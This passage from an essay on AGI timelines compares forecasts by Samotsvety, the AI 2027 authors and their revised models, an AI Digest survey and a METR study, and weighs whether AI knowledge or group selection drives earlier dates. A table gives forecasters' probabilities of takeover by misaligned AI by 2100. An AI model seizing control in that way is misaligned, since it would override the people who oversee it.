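Most of the people compared so far had either a record of accurate forecasts or a good knowledge of AI, but a few groups have some of both. If superforecasters expect AGI late because they know too little about machine learning, forecasters who are just as skilled but know more should expect it sooner and make more accurate shorter-term forecasts about AI.

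### Samotsvety

Eli Lifland, who proposed the spectrum from geopolitics to chess, started the forecasting group Samotsvety with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. The three competed as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site later renamed INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that they won in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 they scored −3.259, where lower is better, compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the site's professional forecasters. They later invited other people with strong records, and half of the group's 16 listed members are superforecasters.

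Their knowledge of AI is more modest. Samotsvety (2022) estimates that about five members had some expertise. As a student, Lifland had researched how to make AI systems harder to fool, and another member was doing a doctorate in machine learning. Most members had at least skimmed a long report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might seek power, which the group discussed over several weekly meetings. The group knew more about the arguments about AGI than about how to build AI systems.

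In January 2023, eight Samotsvety members forecast when AI would pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to identify the AI. The AI had to pass against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. The table compares the results from Samotsvety (2023) with the XPT superforecasters' median forecasts of whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Probability of AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
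|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, average | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Samotsvety, lowest member | 20% | 44% | 67% |
| Samotsvety, highest member | 40% | 75% | 93% |
| XPT superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

Even Samotsvety's most sceptical member gave more than twice the XPT superforecasters' probability for 2050. But the two groups answered different questions, and Samotsvety's members answered later, after ChatGPT came out. They said that using the latest AI systems had influenced them.

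An earlier Samotsvety forecast allows a fairer comparison because it used almost the same definition of AGI as the XPT's post-tournament survey. In September 2022, Samotsvety's members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. Different definitions therefore don't fully explain the gap.

Samotsvety's members also explained how their reasoning had changed. Some still gave weight to simple outside views such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. If something hasn't happened in n years, the law puts the chance of it happening in the next m years at

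m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Researchers had been trying to build intelligent machines for about 67 years by the start of 2023, so the chance of success in the 27 years to 2050 would be 27 ÷ 95, or about 28%. That is much closer to the XPT superforecasters' 20.5% than to Samotsvety's 63%. Samotsvety's figure came mostly from the inside view, as its members imagined AI's progress year by year and estimated the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan.

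It is unclear whether the inside view made these forecasters more accurate. Samotsvety notes that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. Its forecast for the MATH benchmark was far too low, although its members had both a track record and knowledge of AI.

### AI 2027 and the model behind it

Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project with Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company in 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within the year.

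The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that the chance of even faster progress was about one in five.

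The authors replaced their original timeline model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the new one, which has three stages:

1. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone the authors call the Automated Coder. It allows for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up its own development.
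2. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise it fizzles out until developers add more compute.

The model runs many simulations, drawing each input from a range. Data support some of the ranges, and the authors guessed the rest. They also adjust the results by judgment. Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

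### Criticisms of the original model

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published the most detailed criticism of the original model, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The main objection was to the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

A curve of this kind largely determines the answer in advance. Suppose the horizon takes five months to double now, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only

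5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the horizon would become infinite in just over four years. The date would be the same whether today's horizon were one hour or one second, because the calculation uses only the doubling time.

The authors reply that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must reach infinity at some point. That is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but it doesn't show whether such growth had begun by 2025. Lifland had given it a 45% chance, before counting any speed-up from AI doing research.

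The authors disagreed with most of the criticisms but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems titotal and another critic raised moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The authors had also published a graph with a curve the model had not produced.

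Titotal, who had only some familiarity with AI, helped find errors that shifted a model's forecast by more than two years. General modelling skill mattered here as much as knowledge of the field. One reader complained, however, that titotal was an outsider and that people who had worked at top AI companies should choose a model's assumptions.

Forecasting experience may have helped too. Lifland did not fully trust the original model, and gave a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model's output was December 2028. He now thinks his later date was closer to right.

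The authors also defend their model more broadly, arguing that the alternative is "vibes" and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* makes a similar argument, although its author also found the curve suspicious. Publishing the model let critics find its errors, as Crox did with Cotra's model. But readers who saw only the scenario could not tell how much of the date depended on guesses.

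### How the dates moved later and then earlier

By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They say that improvements to their model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that METR's latest results convinced them that time horizons were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

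Part of the change came from intuition. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A threefold increase is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this judgment alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

In August the authors added a method based on "uplift", how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A programmer whom AI doesn't help has an uplift of 1, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks how fast uplift minus 1 is growing. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The Automated Coder would then be

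5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

away, in spring 2028. If uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range from METR's experiment, the same calculation would give 33 months, or spring 2029. METR thinks that experiment underestimated uplift. But Kokotajlo's estimate relied partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as fast, and METR has found that people exaggerate such gains.

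The largest change came in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

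All the authors now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up factor from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate of 2 implies a speed-up from AI of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the ends of the range imply about 1.2 and 2.4. Other forecasters also changed their dates in response to METR's report, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

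A shift of years in a forecaster's median isn't necessarily a failure. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. An arrival in 2027 would be surprising under that forecast but would not refute it. But the wide range shows how uncertain even a skilled forecaster with a detailed model was about the date.

### How closely events have followed the scenario

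The AI Futures Project also compares events with *AI 2027*. In August 2026, it estimated that AI had progressed at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, so they would have expected events to happen somewhat later than in the scenario.

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put the pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. OpenAI's revenue had slightly beaten the forecast, at around $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025. The scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.

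The estimate depends on which predictions the authors count and how they average them. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75–84%. In the August grading, they also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. This may have made the pace look faster.

Some predictions about politics and society did worse. In the scenario, China has combined its AI projects by mid-2026 and AI is a much greater public concern. The authors found no sign that China had combined its projects, and they call public concern their biggest error. Knowing how AI systems work gave them little help with either prediction.

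The 70–90% figure is also weak evidence about the scenario's boldest claim, that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. That part takes place in 2027, and someone could have predicted revenue and benchmark scores well for 2025 and 2026 without any idea whether AI will advance that fast.

### The AI Digest survey

The accurate FrontierMath forecast that Epoch AI reported came from an AI Digest survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience of AI. The respondents also forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025 on benchmarks of machine-learning research (RE-Bench), software (SWE-bench Verified), computer security (Cybench) and everyday computer use (OSWorld). The table shows the results from Epoch AI. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model where it had set a record.

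| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast for RE-Bench was almost as close as the one for FrontierMath. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, and the one for OSWorld was almost 13 points too low. These opposite errors are about the same size on the log-odds scale, so people who knew AI did not consistently overestimate or underestimate benchmark scores. The error on Cybench was about twice as large.

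Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid publishing high ones, since an AI good at computer security would look dangerous and invite scrutiny. They were wrong about companies' behavior, not about machine learning. Others had not extended the trend.

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate, as they had been for other forecasters. The survey started from an outdated figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, but even threefold growth from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

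The respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Like *AI 2027*, they may have assumed that other people would find AI as important as they did.

Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those with later dates. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not significant. The accuracy of one year's forecasts therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's AGI date.

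People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while the researcher Ege Erdil has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to different views on how strongly benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI, a question that benchmark scores can't settle.

The survey had no comparison group of superforecasters, so it can't show that knowledge of AI made the respondents more accurate. Cotra, who came third, and the well-known forecaster Peter Wildeford, who came 14th, both have forecasting experience and knowledge of AI. But the survey asked only a few questions about one year, so luck could have had a large effect on the rankings. In January 2026, AI Futures Project announced a new survey on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, which nobody can fully score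 until the year is over.

### Whether AI will speed up AI research

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports on a pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute compared ten superforecasters with eight experts. All eight experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and five had relevant research experience or advanced degrees.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, defined as effective compute growing as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

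The researchers then asked how the forecasters' answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. This suggests that most of the gap came from disagreement about whether AI would become that capable, which technical knowledge should help to predict.

The superforecasters and the experts did not agree about what rapid progress would do to society. The study asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming that AI progress became three or ten times as fast did not close this gap. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to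 prevent such events, much as the sceptics had in the adversarial collaboration of 2023.

METR calls these results only suggestive because a few people's answers could change the medians. Its estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast in late 2026 makes the superforecasters' 8% look too low, but doesn't settle whether it is. The threefold pace would have to hold on average for two years ending before 2029, which means starting by early 2027 at the latest.

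### Learning about AI or joining people who worry about it

The people in these groups mostly expect AGI earlier than the XPT's superforecasters did, but they may not have reached that view by learning about AI. Many were already worried about AI, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join such a group, just as they have more reason to work at an AI company. Samotsvety also recruited some members through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that this gave the group more members who are effective altruists.

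In 2022, Lifland tested for this by separating out the five forecasters, out of 11, who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining.

| Samotsvety's forecasts, September 2022 | All 11 | The five |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% |

The table understates how much the five differed from the other six, because the figures for all 11 include the five. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts, then averaged the logarithm of the odds. If we ignore the dropped forecasts, the other six would have averaged about 38% both for AGI within 20 years and for a takeover. The two subgroups therefore differed much more about the danger of AI than about when AGI would arrive.

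Even the five forecasters gave AGI a 26% chance by 2042, twice the 13% that the XPT superforecasters gave it by 2070. Prior involvement in effective altruism can't explain that gap. But the five had chosen to take part in an AI exercise and had spent weeks discussing AI with colleagues who were more worried, and they were a very small group.

Forecasts recorded before people studied AI closely would be better evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) trace two histories of such forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They inferred Kokotajlo's first median from a forecast of a 30% chance by 2040.

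| Median date for AGI, as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |

Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland started with an early date. Kokotajlo's median in 2018 was close to those in surveys of AI researchers, and it had reached 2029 before he joined OpenAI in 2022. In 2021, Lifland assumed that people who expected AGI early were more likely to take an interest in AI, as superforecasters' defenders argue. He moved his date to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

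This looks more like learning from events than joining a group of like-minded people. But Lifland thinks a later shift, from 2038 to 2035, came at least partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. He also can't remember exactly why he had moved to 2038. Kokotajlo had followed AI since about 2013 and already thought AGI might arrive in his lifetime, so his first recorded forecast came after he took an interest.

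These two men are also an unrepresentative sample, because both became well known for expecting AGI soon. Suppose 100 forecasters who all expect AGI in 2060 spend a year studying AI. Thirty change their date to 2035 and make AI their career, 40 keep their date, and 30 change theirs to 2085 and go back to forecasting elections. The average date is still 2060, but someone who interviews only the 30 who made AI their career will find that all of them moved their date 25 years earlier after studying AI.

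To avoid this problem, researchers could ask a large group of forecasters when they expect AGI, pay a random half to study machine learning for several months, and then question everyone again, including those who lost interest. Some of those paid to study could build and train models, while others only read the arguments about AGI. If these two subgroups changed their dates by the same amount, practical knowledge would matter less than critics of superforecasters suppose. The researchers would also need to score everyone's short-term AI forecasts, since studying AI could change people's minds without making them more accurate.

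The superforecasters in LEAP are the closest existing comparison, because the institute recruited them for their accuracy, not their interest in AI. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, so good forecasters can expect AGI well before 2060 without having joined an AI-focused group. But they gave that date in spring 2026, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2029 and Lifland's about 2033.
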